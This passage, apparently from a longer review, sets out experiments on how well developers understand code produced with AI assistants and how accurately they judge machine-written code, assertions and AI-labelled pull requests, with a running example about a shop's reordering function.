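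This also affects how to interpret experiments. Participants who know they are looking for security faults will probably find more of them than they would in a normal working day. A high detection rate in such an experiment would show what reviewers can do when they concentrate on one kind of fault, not how often they notice it while also checking names, tests and design. Focusing on security might even make them more likely to miss a mistake in the shop's reordering rule.

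### Other reasons for reviewing code

Judging code review only by the faults it finds leaves out much of what developers want from it. Bacchelli and Bird asked the 873 programmers to rank their top three reasons for doing code review.

| Reason | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 44% | 78% |
| Improving the code, for example its readability | 39% | 78% |
| Finding a better solution | 17% | 57% |
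| Keeping the team informed | 9% | 38% |
| Spreading knowledge | 8% | 38% |
| Sharing ownership of the code | 6% | 27% |

The first column adds up to more than 100 percent, apparently because some programmers ranked more than one reason first. Even so, improving the code was almost as important to them as finding defects.

The programmers said that finding defects and finding a better solution require clearly more understanding than the other purposes, with defects requiring slightly more of the two. Clara has to know what the current code does and what else the system could do to suggest a better way of ordering boxes, but she needs to understand only a few lines to point out that `left` would be clearer as `units_left`.

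Keeping a design consistent falls somewhere in between. A reviewer can check names and layout against the team's rules without knowing what the code is for. But to decide whether the box size belongs in `units_to_order` or with the supplier's details, Clara has to know how the rest of the program is organised.

Code review can make code more readable even when the reviewer does not fully understand it, because a competent reviewer's confusion is evidence that the author should make the code clearer. But that confusion is a serious problem if the team is relying on the reviewer to find faults.

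Keeping the team informed requires the least understanding. One developer at Microsoft added a mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone on the team would hear about the change. In the shop example, colleagues would only need to know that the shop now orders some products in boxes.

Some managers wanted code review to produce "backup developers" who could take over when the main expert on a piece of code was unavailable. Sharing responsibility in this way requires reviewers to understand a change well enough to repair it alone. A reviewer who has only skimmed the change could not do that, even if they share the blame for it.

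When a review is meant to spread knowledge, reviewers do not need to know the code well at the start, because they are expected to learn it by reviewing. Google's researchers tried to measure this learning by counting the different files each developer had edited or reviewed. This total was clearly larger than the number of files edited, and it grew with time at the company. Developers who had joined within the past year also received more than twice as many comments per change as more experienced colleagues.

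The researchers suggest that reviewers have fewer questions as they get to know the code, which makes the time spent on teaching worthwhile. More experienced authors may also write clearer code, or reviewers may trust them more. The file counts show that code review exposes developers to more of the program, but they don't measure how much of it developers understand.

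## How well developers understand code they produced with AI

Five recent experiments tested how well people understood code after programming with AI. In three of them, people scored lower when the AI did more of the work. In the other two, the researchers found no clear difference, but both were small and mainly involved existing programs.

### Why writing code helps people understand it

To write `units_to_order`, a developer has to decide what to subtract from what, which comparison sign to use and what to return when there is enough stock. They may make a mistake, such as returning `left - minimum`, and then have to work out why the shop is ordering a negative number of units. By the time the function works, they have built a mental model of it without trying to.

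A developer who asks an LLM for the same function can skip these decisions and mistakes. They can still build a mental model by tracing the code or asking questions about it, but the function will work whether or not they do. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that writing code produces understanding as a by-product, while accepting generated code may not.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool or other physical aid, such as a calendar. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes three experiments on it by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants. Offloading improved people's performance on a task but lowered their scores on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people had to offload but knew the test was coming. People can therefore still learn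 when they use a tool, but they seem to learn less when they see no reason to remember.

### Cognitive debt

Oertel and colleagues define individual cognitive debt as a person not understanding a system well enough for a specific task. Like Wyrich's definition of comprehension, this depends on what the person is trying to do. A developer who generated `units_to_order` and will never touch it again has no cognitive debt. But if the supplier switches to boxes of 100 and the developer can't tell which line to change, they first have to gain the understanding they lack. Developers can also have cognitive debt without using AI, for example when they take over a colleague's code or forget their own.

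Storey uses the term for a team whose shared understanding of a system is eroding. A team could have this problem even if each developer understood their own code. For instance, the only person who knew why two suppliers needed different ordering rules might have left.

The word "debt" comes from Cunningham's 1992 comparison of releasing immature code to borrowing money. The team gains time now but risks slower work later. Similarly, a developer who accepts code without understanding it may save time now, but correcting or extending that code may take longer.

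Some researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in a person's own thinking or skills. That is a different problem from not understanding a piece of code, because an excellent programmer can have a large gap in understanding if they haven't read the code. None of the five experiments measured a team's understanding, so they provide evidence only about individuals.

### Testing people on their own code

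Oertel and colleagues found that none of the 95 papers in the mapping study described earlier measured how well participants understood their own code. They designed an experiment to do this. The 35 people who completed it included students, academic staff and professional developers, all with at least basic Java skills.

Each person received three tasks, each requiring a single method: removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one task without AI, solved another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and revealed the condition only after the person had read the description. This kept the expectation of AI help from making people read less carefully, at least for the first two tasks. The researchers also tested each solution, and people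 had to revise any that failed.

The participants did not know that a comprehension test would follow. The researchers planted four mutations in each of the two solutions each participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They changed numbers, conditions, calculations and the order of steps, but made sure the code would still compile. Participants then had to find the mutations without any other tools.

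| | Self-written | LLM-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, plain average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault found, model estimate | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

People understood LLM-assisted code less well than code they had written themselves, but clearly better than code they had never seen. They evidently learned something about the code from writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting the code into the program.

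The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the seconds per fault, which reduces the influence of a few very slow searches. Its coefficient for self-written code compared with LLM-assisted code is −0.245. To turn a difference between logarithms into a ratio, the researchers raise *e*, about 2.718, to that power:

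*e*<sup>−0.245</sup> ≈ 0.783

The estimated time per fault was 32.5 seconds for self-written code and 41.6 seconds for LLM-assisted code, so self-written code took about 22 percent less time. The 95 percent confidence interval for this reduction runs from 1 to 38 percent. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that a difference exists, but not much information about its size.

The paper mistakenly reverses the two conditions when it reports that participants took 268 percent longer per fault in self-written code than in unseen code. They took 2.68 times as long in the unseen code (87.2 divided by 32.5), which is 168 percent longer.

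Seconds per fault combines time and correctness, which has the drawbacks described earlier. If someone found no faults, their score was the full length of their search, the same as if they had found one fault in that time. The paper does not report a separate statistical test of the number of faults found.

### Memory or understanding

Participants may have found more faults in code they wrote themselves partly because they remembered what it looked like. They said they remembered the original code for 59 percent of the faults they found in self-written code, compared with 34 percent in LLM-assisted code.

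Memory seems to account for much of the difference, based on a rough calculation. The percentages in the table correspond to 124 of 140 faults found in self-written code and 112 of 140 in LLM-assisted code. If people found about 74 and 38 of these by remembering them, they found 76 percent of the remaining faults in self-written code and 72 percent in LLM-assisted code, a much smaller gap than between the original 88.5 and 80 percent. The calculation is imperfect because people might have found some of the remembered faults by reasoning anyway.

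Oertel and colleagues argue that the result still matters, because memory and understanding both help a developer work on code. That is fair, but the experiment tested people in the same session they programmed in. Developers often return to code after months, when they may have forgotten much of what they wrote, so the advantage of having written it could be smaller. Alternatively, they might remember the reasons for a design longer than the exact lines, which would preserve some of the advantage.

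The participants were partly aware of the difference. Before the fault search, 33 people rated how well they understood their two solutions on a five-point scale. Twelve rated the self-written code higher, three rated the LLM-assisted code higher, and 18 rated them equally. Higher ratings were associated with faster searches, so people could judge their own understanding to some extent.

### Whether the time saved was worth it

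On average, people took 14 minutes 31 seconds to program with the LLM and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. Those who used the LLM saved about ten minutes but later spent 30 seconds longer looking for faults. If the longer search were the only drawback, they would have had to search the same code about 20 times to lose the time they had saved.

However, the 35 participants also missed 12 more faults in total. Together, they saved about six hours of programming but spent about 18 minutes longer searching for faults, a net saving of nearly half an hour for each additional fault missed. That would be worthwhile if the fault printed a grade in the wrong format, but not if it sent incorrect invoices to thousands of customers. Four faults in one short method is far more than most working code contains, so developers would usually have fewer to miss.

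Participants do not seem to have spent the time they saved on extra checking. In the screen recordings, the researchers found no obvious difference in how participants verified self-written and LLM-assisted code. For example, 25 ran the supplied tests on their self-written code and 27 on their LLM-assisted code. Ten admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self.

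The tasks were small, which limits how far these results apply. Someone who has forgotten a single method can reread all of it quickly. In a large program, they might also have to find out which other code depends on it, as Clara did when she discovered the second supplier. Three participants saw little or no difference for such small tasks but expected one in larger tasks, which the experiment cannot test.

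The AI was also weak by current standards. For data protection, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B on their own hardware, with its "thinking" mode switched off to make it faster. Given only the description of the grading task, it failed to solve the task on the first try in all ten attempts. Participants who had to correct its code may have learned about the code by doing so. A stronger model might have given them less reason to read the code, but it might also have written code closer to what a developer expects, which would be easier to understand. The experiment used only a chat, so its figures do not carry over to coding agents.

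### When an agent writes the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent writes most of the code. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a version of tic-tac-toe in which players take two turns at a time on a five-by-five board. They randomly gave half of the students an agent that edited the code directly. The other half got a chatbot that could not see the code and was supposed to give only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

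The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own website without seeing the rest of its code.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
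| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users recognised their own code only slightly more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing. This shows they remembered little of it, but developers can look up the exact wording when they need it. It is more worrying that they were worse at saying what a piece of code was for, even though they could see it in the question.

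The two groups were, however, equally good at predicting the effect of a change (last row), which is one of the more useful things a developer can do with a mental model. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. Both explanations are plausible. Each user could play the game in a browser and see what it did without knowing which code was responsible.

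Every student had different code, so the researchers used another LLM to write the questions from templates. Students with unfinished websites might have received easier questions, which would have favoured the chatbot users. However, agent users still scored lower after the researchers accounted for how complete each website was, so easier questions probably do not explain the gap.

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own website. They all used the restricted chatbot for this. Only 16 percent had expected to have to extend their code. The former agent users did about as well as the others, although they had started with more complete websites. The researchers think the better starting code helped these students about as much as their poorer understanding held them back. A statistical analysis supports this but cannot establish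 it, because the researchers randomly assigned only the tools, not the students' levels of understanding.

The agent also made it harder to tell from students' websites who was good at programming. Students who had scored higher on an initial web development test built better websites with the chatbot, but not with the agent, because nearly all agent users' websites met most of the requirements. In both groups, students with stronger backgrounds understood their code better. A team that judged new developers only by their finished work could therefore miss large differences in what they understood.

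### Learning something new

Developers also have to learn new tools as they work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this with 52 developers, most of whom had at least four years of programming experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it and were told to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to produce complete solutions.

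Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered the ideas behind the library, reading code that used it and finding errors in that code. The AI group scored 17 percent lower (d = 0.738, p = 0.010), which the researchers describe as two grade points. The AI group also did not finish the earlier task significantly faster. Some participants asked the AI up to 15 questions or spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions, which used up much of the time they might have saved.

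Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's better scores to its members running into errors and solving them on their own. Similarly, five participants interviewed by Oertel and colleagues said they had learned from their own programming mistakes where to look for faults later.

The AI company Anthropic summarises the result as a decrease in "mastery". Shen did the research through its fellowship programme, and Tamkin works there. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so a bias towards its products would have favoured the opposite result.

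This experiment measured understanding of a library, which is slightly different from cognitive debt, because a developer can understand a library well and still not know what a particular program does with it. But a developer who does not understand the library will struggle to judge any code that uses it, including code an AI writes later.

### Working on an existing program

Most professional developers change existing programs. In the GitHub Copilot study mentioned earlier, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students part of a sports analytics application with about 3,800 lines of code. The students had 30 minutes to add one feature without Copilot and another 30 to add a similar feature with it. After each half hour, they answered questions about the application, such as which function to inspect for a given fault or what removing a block of code would do.

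With Copilot, the 15 students finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48 percent with Copilot and 52 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. Copilot may still have affected comprehension, because with so few students and such varied scores, the researchers could easily have missed a drop of one or two points out of 15.

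Every student worked without Copilot first. By the second half they knew the application better, which should have raised their scores with Copilot, but they may also have been tired, which would have lowered those scores. They had also already taken one comprehension test, so they could expect another. If Grinschgl's results apply to programming, expecting a test could alone have prevented much of the harm from offloading.

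In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to a larger program, an online shop with 247 files. The task required changes to at least five files. One group could use the free version of ChatGPT, and the other only ordinary web resources. Both groups then added a login function with no outside help. After each task, the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and judged whether statements about the solution were true.

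Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between the groups, but Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hid large differences between individuals. They divided the students into three types. "Self-sufficient" developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers worked quickly with AI, but understood little and struggled without it.

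These types usefully describe how people work, but they are weak evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding. The researchers developed the types from the same data they used to compare the students, and their description of the AI-steered type includes poor understanding. To test this, a new experiment would have to sort people by how they used AI before looking at their comprehension scores.

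### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | What the test covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | LLM chat or no AI | Their own code | 80% of faults found with AI, 88.5% without |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent or restricted chatbot | Their own code | Agent users lower on three of four question types |
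| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | LLM chat or no AI | A new library | 17% lower with AI |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | Copilot or no AI | An existing program | 48% with AI, 52% without, not significant |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 students | ChatGPT or no AI | A change to an existing program | No major difference |

The simplest explanation is that the two experiments without a clear difference were too small to detect one. They had the fewest participants, and their results are compatible with a moderate loss of understanding.

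The tasks also differed. In the experiments on people's own code, the comparison group had made most of the decisions they were tested on. Other people had written most of the sports application, so students had to read the existing code to understand it, with or without Copilot. Half an hour was not enough for most of them to understand it well. Researchers could check this explanation by asking separate questions about the existing code and the code participants had just added. If it is right, AI should make a larger difference to answers about the added code.

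The experiments also made different comparisons. People using the chatbot in Balepur's experiment had to write code themselves, whereas those in the experiments by Oertel's group and by Shen and Tamkin could get whole solutions from the chat. Balepur's chatbot users were therefore closer to the people working without AI in the other two experiments. His results show the effect of delegating most of the writing, but a team can't use them to predict what would happen if it banned AI altogether.

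Finally, people in the same group used AI in very different ways, so each group's average depends on who happened to be in it.

### Habits that go with better understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of all their participants and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | Quiz score | Time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then worked to understand it | 86% | 24 min |
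| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegated the coding | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Relied on the assistant more as they went on | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check code | 24% | 31 min |

The people with the highest scores had let the AI write code, so it is possible to generate code with AI and still understand it. They took only four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated the work. The people who relied on the assistant for debugging were the slowest and had the lowest quiz scores. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper about how programmers develop skills, points out that these groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin did not formally test where the effect was concentrated. One or two unusual participants could change a group's average considerably.

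In the Copilot experiment, students who checked the code more often tended to understand it better. Qiao and colleagues divided the 15 students into higher- and lower-scoring groups. On average, the higher-scoring students went back to inspect the code 10.8 times after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They also spent 21 percent of their time writing code, about twice as much as the lower-scoring students. The lower-scoring students spent 24 percent of their time reading Copilot's responses.

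Developers can miss important information when they read an AI's explanation of code instead of the code itself. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of AI-assisted code comprehension, some participants read the AI's explanations and very little of the code. One of them said this had taken longer and that they had missed "a lot of vital information". The explanations that helped Shen and Tamkin's participants may have worked because people used them alongside the code.

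Balepur's agent users showed a similar pattern. Those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt averaged 62 percent. Students who copied the requirements into their prompts averaged 65 percent, and those who translated them into technical instructions averaged 74 percent. Some students used more than one method, and their scores count towards the average for each method they used. Agent users also tended to understand their code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments.

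In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants took longer to find faults when more of their final code came from the LLM or when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. They were especially slow when both amounts were high. This analysis was unplanned and covered only 35 solutions, so its exact figures are unreliable, but the direction agrees with the other experiments.

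These findings don't prove that these habits cause better understanding. Someone who already understands a program knows where to look and what to check, while someone who is lost may have little choice but to accept the AI's answer. Balepur's careful reviewers had scored 71 percent on the initial skills test, compared with 60 percent for those who let changes through automatically. The researchers found the same pattern after accounting for those scores, but a short quiz can't measure every relevant difference between people. Qiao and colleagues describe their finding about checking as an association.

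Oertel's, Balepur's and Shen's teams randomly assigned who worked with which tool on which task, so the lower scores in their experiments probably resulted from the tools and how people tended to use them. The teams did not assign people's habits, so the random assignment can't show whether a particular habit lowered scores.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers a way to study habits more closely, by linking people's prompts and screen recordings to how well they later explain their solution and how they reached it. This could show whether checking comes before or after understanding. To test whether checking *causes* understanding, researchers would need to give everyone the same agent and require a randomly chosen half to inspect and explain each change before accepting it. They would also need to record the extra time this takes, since it could offset much of the time the agent saves.

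## How accurately people judge machine-written code

The experiments in the previous section tested what people knew about code they had just produced. Reviewers also have to decide whether code is correct and how much to trust their own judgement. In this section's most direct test, programmers recognised most of the correct machine-written statements about code but accepted about half of the wrong ones, and they were just as confident when they were mistaken.

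### Judging assertions

An assertion is a statement that a program checks as it runs. If the statement is false, the program stops with an error. Here are three assertions about `result`, the number that `units_to_order` returns:

```python
assert result >= 0
assert stock - sold + result >= minimum
assert stock - sold + result == minimum
```

The first assertion is correct but incomplete, because it would still hold if the function always returned zero. The second would catch that fault. The third looks equally reasonable, but it is guaranteed to hold only when the shop orders something. With 50 units in stock, 10 sold and a minimum of 20, the shop has 40 left and rightly orders nothing, so the third assertion fails even though the function is correct.

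Some researchers hope LLMs can write assertions like these, so developers can check a short statement of what the code should do instead of reading all of it. This works only if developers notice when an assertion is wrong. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals.

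Each participant worked through ten examples, each containing a short function, a description of what it should do, and an LLM-written assertion about its result. Most examples also had a comment explaining the assertion. Participants assumed the function was correct and decided whether the assertion was. They also rated how completely the assertion captured the function's behaviour, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

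| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when participants judged accurately | 103 s | 123 s |
| Average time when participants were mistaken | 108 s | 97 s |

Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, so the 49 percent does not mean they were guessing. They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy would be about 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

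A review this accurate is not very useful. Suppose an LLM writes 100 assertions and 90 are correct. At these rates, a reviewer would accept about 67 of the correct assertions and five of the ten incorrect ones. This would raise the share of correct assertions from 90 to about 93 percent, but the reviewer would also reject more than 20 correct ones. This calculation assumes that people are equally accurate when mistakes are rare, which the experiment did not test.

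Participants' confidence did not separate their good judgements from their bad ones. It averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 out of five whether the assertion was correct or not and whether the participant was right or not. If reviewers had flagged the assertions they felt unsure about, those would not have included an unusual number of mistakes. The paper calls this overconfidence, but that conclusion is less firm because a rating of four out of five is not a claim to be right 80 percent of the time, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures.

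Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, or practice with assertions or LLMs predicted accuracy.

### Why wrong assertions get through

Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or that finding a mistake may be harder than confirming that something is right. The times in the table fit the second explanation, since participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 26 seconds longer on average than those who accepted one.

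The gap was largest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. 92 percent of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10 percent recognised the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion fails when an element appears twice in the first list. Neither example in the function's description includes such a list, so participants had to think of one themselves.

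For another function, on matching brackets, the pattern was reversed. Only 18 percent recognised the correct assertion as correct, while 82 percent recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. A general readiness to trust AI cannot explain why most people rejected a correct assertion. The experiment also had no assertions written by people, so it can't show whether programmers are worse at judging machine-written ones.

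To find out how people reached their decisions, the researchers asked ten other programmers to think aloud about five of the functions. Participants compared the assertion with the description piece by piece, traced the assertion's logic, tried examples that should pass, looked for examples that would fail, or relied on intuition. They often combined several methods.

A failing example is the most convincing evidence that an assertion is wrong. Participants gave a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. A reviewer who works this way is unlikely to look for a failing example when an assertion seems correct, which is when they most need one.

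Participants used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got seven of those wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition may have caused some of the mistakes, but participants may also have used it when an assertion was too difficult to work through.

In the main experiment, people were somewhat better at judging completeness. They tended to rate a correct assertion higher when it caught more deliberately faulty versions of the function. The correlation was only 0.18, so the researchers' conclusion that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness is generous.

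### Whether explanations help

Some comments in the experiment matched the assertion exactly, while others were stricter, looser or wrong. For the second assertion about `units_to_order`, a looser comment might mention only that the shop has some stock left after ordering.

Kaufman and Murali preregistered the prediction that comments would help people judge assertions, but their experiment found no overall benefit. Participants were not significantly more accurate with comments that matched the assertion exactly than with no comment. They also took about 20 seconds longer when there was a comment to read.

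Looser comments may have done some harm. Participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments (p = 0.037), but more confident than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99, p = 0.005). The evidence for lower accuracy is fairly weak because the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. The increase in confidence is better supported, and it agrees with earlier experiments in which people found comments helpful but understood the code no better.

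Exact comments did not help, possibly because they explain what an assertion means but not whether it is right. An exact comment on the third assertion would be "After ordering, the stock equals the minimum", which sounds sensible but repeats the mistake in plain English. It might be more useful to describe a case in which the shop orders nothing and ask the reviewer whether the assertion should still hold.

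### Confidence in a verdict and in one's own understanding

Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues rated something different, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. In that experiment, people who rated their understanding of a solution higher also found faults in it faster.

Oertel's participants rated two solutions they had just produced, and they knew how much of each they had written themselves, so they had good evidence about which one they understood better. Kaufman and Murali's participants rated a single verdict on an assertion they had first seen about two minutes earlier. If they had not thought of a list with repeated elements, they had no reason to feel less sure.

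The tests also differed in that Oertel's participants knew there were faults to find, while Kaufman and Murali's had to decide whether there was a fault.

Both findings can therefore be true. A developer may know that they understand the invoicing code better than the grading code, and still be wrong about a particular condition in either. If so, a team should take it seriously when a reviewer says they don't know the code well, but give less weight to a reviewer's certainty that a change is correct. Researchers could test this by having people search their own code for faults and then asking how sure they are that they found them all.

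### Watching people check generated code

Eye tracking shows how much attention people give to code before they accept it. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) describes an early experiment in which 21 students wrote a Minesweeper game in Python. They spent 20 minutes working with GitHub Copilot, ten minutes typing while a human partner watched, and ten minutes watching while the partner typed. The eye-tracking results cover 15 of the students.

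Students looked at each word or symbol in the code for an average of 585 milliseconds when they worked with Copilot. With a human partner, they averaged 696 milliseconds when they were typing and 664 when their partner was. Al Madi also saw some students accept Copilot's suggestions with little or no inspection, which he said may mean they relied too much on the AI.

The difference may have other causes. Students produced more code in the same time with Copilot, so they had less time for each word. People also naturally watch code as it appears letter by letter, whereas Copilot's suggestions appear all at once. The study did not measure whether students missed more faults in the suggested code.

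In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects with faulty sections written by Copilot and asked them to find and repair the faults.

Participants mostly checked the code the way they would check code written by a person. They read it to understand what it was for, followed it step by step, and ran it to see what happened. On average, they ran the program about seven times per task but used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, only about twice. Some gave up on repairing a section and rewrote it from scratch.

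Many of them praised the code's style and readability. They also found mistakes they thought no person would make, such as code that gave a lion feathers or hard-coded the expected answers to the sample problems. Neat code can therefore be badly wrong and mislead a reviewer who treats tidiness as a sign of care.

### What an AI label changes

People may review AI-generated code differently because the code is different, or because they know where it came from. Researchers can separate these two effects by showing people the same code but telling them different things about its origin.

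Tang and colleagues told half of their participants that Copilot had written the code and did not tell the other half who had written it. Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 did not realise that an AI had written it. The informed group repaired 58 percent of the 12 faults, compared with 45 percent in the uninformed group (p = 0.042). The informed group also spent more time looking at the material and reported more effort.

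This suggests that knowing the code came from an AI made people more careful, or helped them anticipate its mistakes. But the groups were small, most participants were students, and they all knew their job was to find and repair faults. The success rate reflects their ability to repair a fault as well as to notice it.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each section appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

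Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. On one 25-line section, they spent about 15 seconds (60 percent) longer. The length of their eye movements did not change. The researchers treat short movements as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that participants took more time but did not read more thoroughly. This is a narrow measure of thoroughness, because someone who reads every line twice makes eye movements of the same length as someone who reads each line once.

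Besides giving the code's origin, the label was highlighted on the screen and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt, either to understand the code or to check whether it matched the prompt. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from the prompt and the highlighting. A fairer comparison would give the unlabelled code a highlighted description from a human author.

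Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not count how many each participant found. Their results show that a label can attract attention, but not whether that attention makes reviews more accurate.

A much larger experiment found no effect of an AI label on reviewers' opinions. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code and rate the code and its author. One sentence in each description disclosed whether the author had used AI. The researchers also varied whether the author was a junior or senior engineer.

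The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any rating. Engineers did rate the same code as better, and its author as more competent, when the author had a senior title, so the experiment could detect the effect of a label. But the title was easier to notice. It stayed at the top of the screen, whereas the AI disclosure was a sentence in the description, and the researchers did not check whether each engineer had read the disclosure.

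Earlier studies had found a penalty for using AI. Butler and colleagues report that in one of them, by Gai and colleagues, engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated coworkers who used AI as 9 percent less competent, but that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Nearly all of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, which may be why they showed no such penalty.

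In another experiment, Huang and colleagues found that engineers rejected changes more often when the label attributed them to a machine. The engineers were told that the machine had worked alone, whereas the Microsoft disclosure named a human author who had used AI as a tool. The Microsoft result may therefore not apply to pull requests from coding agents.

These ratings don't measure accuracy. Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained planted faults, but the researchers analysed engineers' ratings and the number of comments, not whether the comments identified the faults. Some engineers left no comments even on faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

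Surveys are less suited to isolating the effect of a label. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked the same people about human-written and AI-written pull requests, but cautions that the situations they remembered may also have differed in code quality and the risk of the change.

### Over-reliance on automation

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting an automated system's output without checking it as carefully as its error rate warrants. A developer might accept a coding agent's change because the last 20 were fine, and miss a fault they would have caught in a colleague's work.

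The experiments with labels found no sign that simply knowing code came from an AI makes people careless. Khojah's participants looked at labelled code for longer, Butler's gave it much the same ratings, and Tang's repaired more faults when they knew that Copilot had written the code.

Al Madi's students paid less attention to code when they worked with Copilot, but they were trying to build a game. In the other three experiments, checking the code was the task. People may check AI-generated code carefully when asked to review it, but much less carefully when they want to finish something else.

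The experiments also contained far more faults than most working code. Half of the assertions Kaufman and Murali used were incorrect, and every section of code that Tang's participants checked had at least one fault. Someone who keeps finding faults has more reason to stay alert than a developer whose AI tool has been right for weeks, and a session of an hour or two cannot show how that developer's habits change over weeks of use.

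Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted half of the incorrect assertions, even though their task was to check them. They may have relied too much on the AI, but the faults were hard to see, so people who trusted it no more than they would a colleague might have made the same mistakes. Telling people to trust AI less would help with over-reliance but would do little for someone who looks carefully and still cannot find the fault.

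To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give professionals the same faulty code, labelled as either human-written or AI-written, and count the faults they find. They would also need to include long runs of correct code, so that participants had time to become complacent.

### A planned study of how professionals decide what to check

Laboratory experiments leave out many of the pressures that affect reviews at work, such as deadlines and company rules. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, plan to study these pressures through interviews. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the researchers have its results, so it provides no evidence of how well professionals judge code.

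The plan contains no hypotheses. The researchers will use grounded theory, which means building a theory from what participants tell them instead of testing an existing one. They intend to interview 20 to 50 professionals and to stop when further interviews add nothing important to the theory.

The researchers have already surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland. Among other things, they asked whether people check AI-generated code differently from human-written code, how they stay productive while managing risks to quality, and whether their trust in AI tools has changed. The answers will help the researchers design the interviews.

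Some of the interviews will use laddering, in which the interviewer keeps asking why something matters. For example, a developer might say they don't let an AI review AI-generated code. Asked why, they might answer that they would lose track of what the code does. Asked why that matters, they might say that knowing what the code does is part of their professional integrity. Määttä and colleagues hope such goals change more slowly than the tools, so that the goals would help predict how developers will check code as AI improves.

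The interviews could show when professionals think they have checked enough and what they do when careful checking conflicts with a deadline, but not whether their judgements are correct. People also do not always describe their own reviewing accurately. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, 20 of the 32 participants reported reviewing labelled and unlabelled code in the same way, but even they tended to give the labelled sections some extra attention.

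## What happens to review when AI raises output

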